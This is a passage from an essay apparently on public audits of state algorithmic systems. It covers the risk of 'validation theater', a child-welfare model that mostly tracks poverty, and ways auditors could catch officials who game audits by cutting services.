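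A more basic objection is that an audit can make a bad system look respectable. Mushkani summarises a common criticism that participation becomes "validation theater" when communities supply legitimacy but have no real influence. The child-welfare system's developers, for example, had trained it to predict which children the state would separate from their families, because that was the easiest outcome to predict, and scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. An audit could have removed the gap between indigenous and other children and still left a system that mostly detected poverty.

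The state hearing should therefore always consider whether to withdraw the system, and the department should have to defend keeping it. Participants in Data & Society's pilots repeatedly asked whether automation suited the problem, which suggests that people will raise this question if they get the chance. This only partly answers the objection, because the state would be running the audit as well as using the software, and would usually prefer a repair to a withdrawal. Campaigners would still need to hold their own public audits, as they do alongside the statutory ones in India, and to be free to boycott the official hearing.

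Officials might avoid bad findings by providing less, as may have happened in the Bihar trial. They could reduce the number of wrongful flags by no longer issuing new cards, or by turning off the software, which would leave no log to audit, and demanding extra papers from everyone.

Auditors would notice this only if they also counted how many people applied, received a card and got work. They could compare audited districts with those still waiting, provided the unit had chosen the order at random. If days of work fell by 30 per cent in the audited districts and 5 per cent in the others, officials should be asked at the state hearing to explain the difference. The law could also spare officials from punishment for honest mistakes if they reported a software fault themselves, so that closing a worksite would no longer be their safest option.
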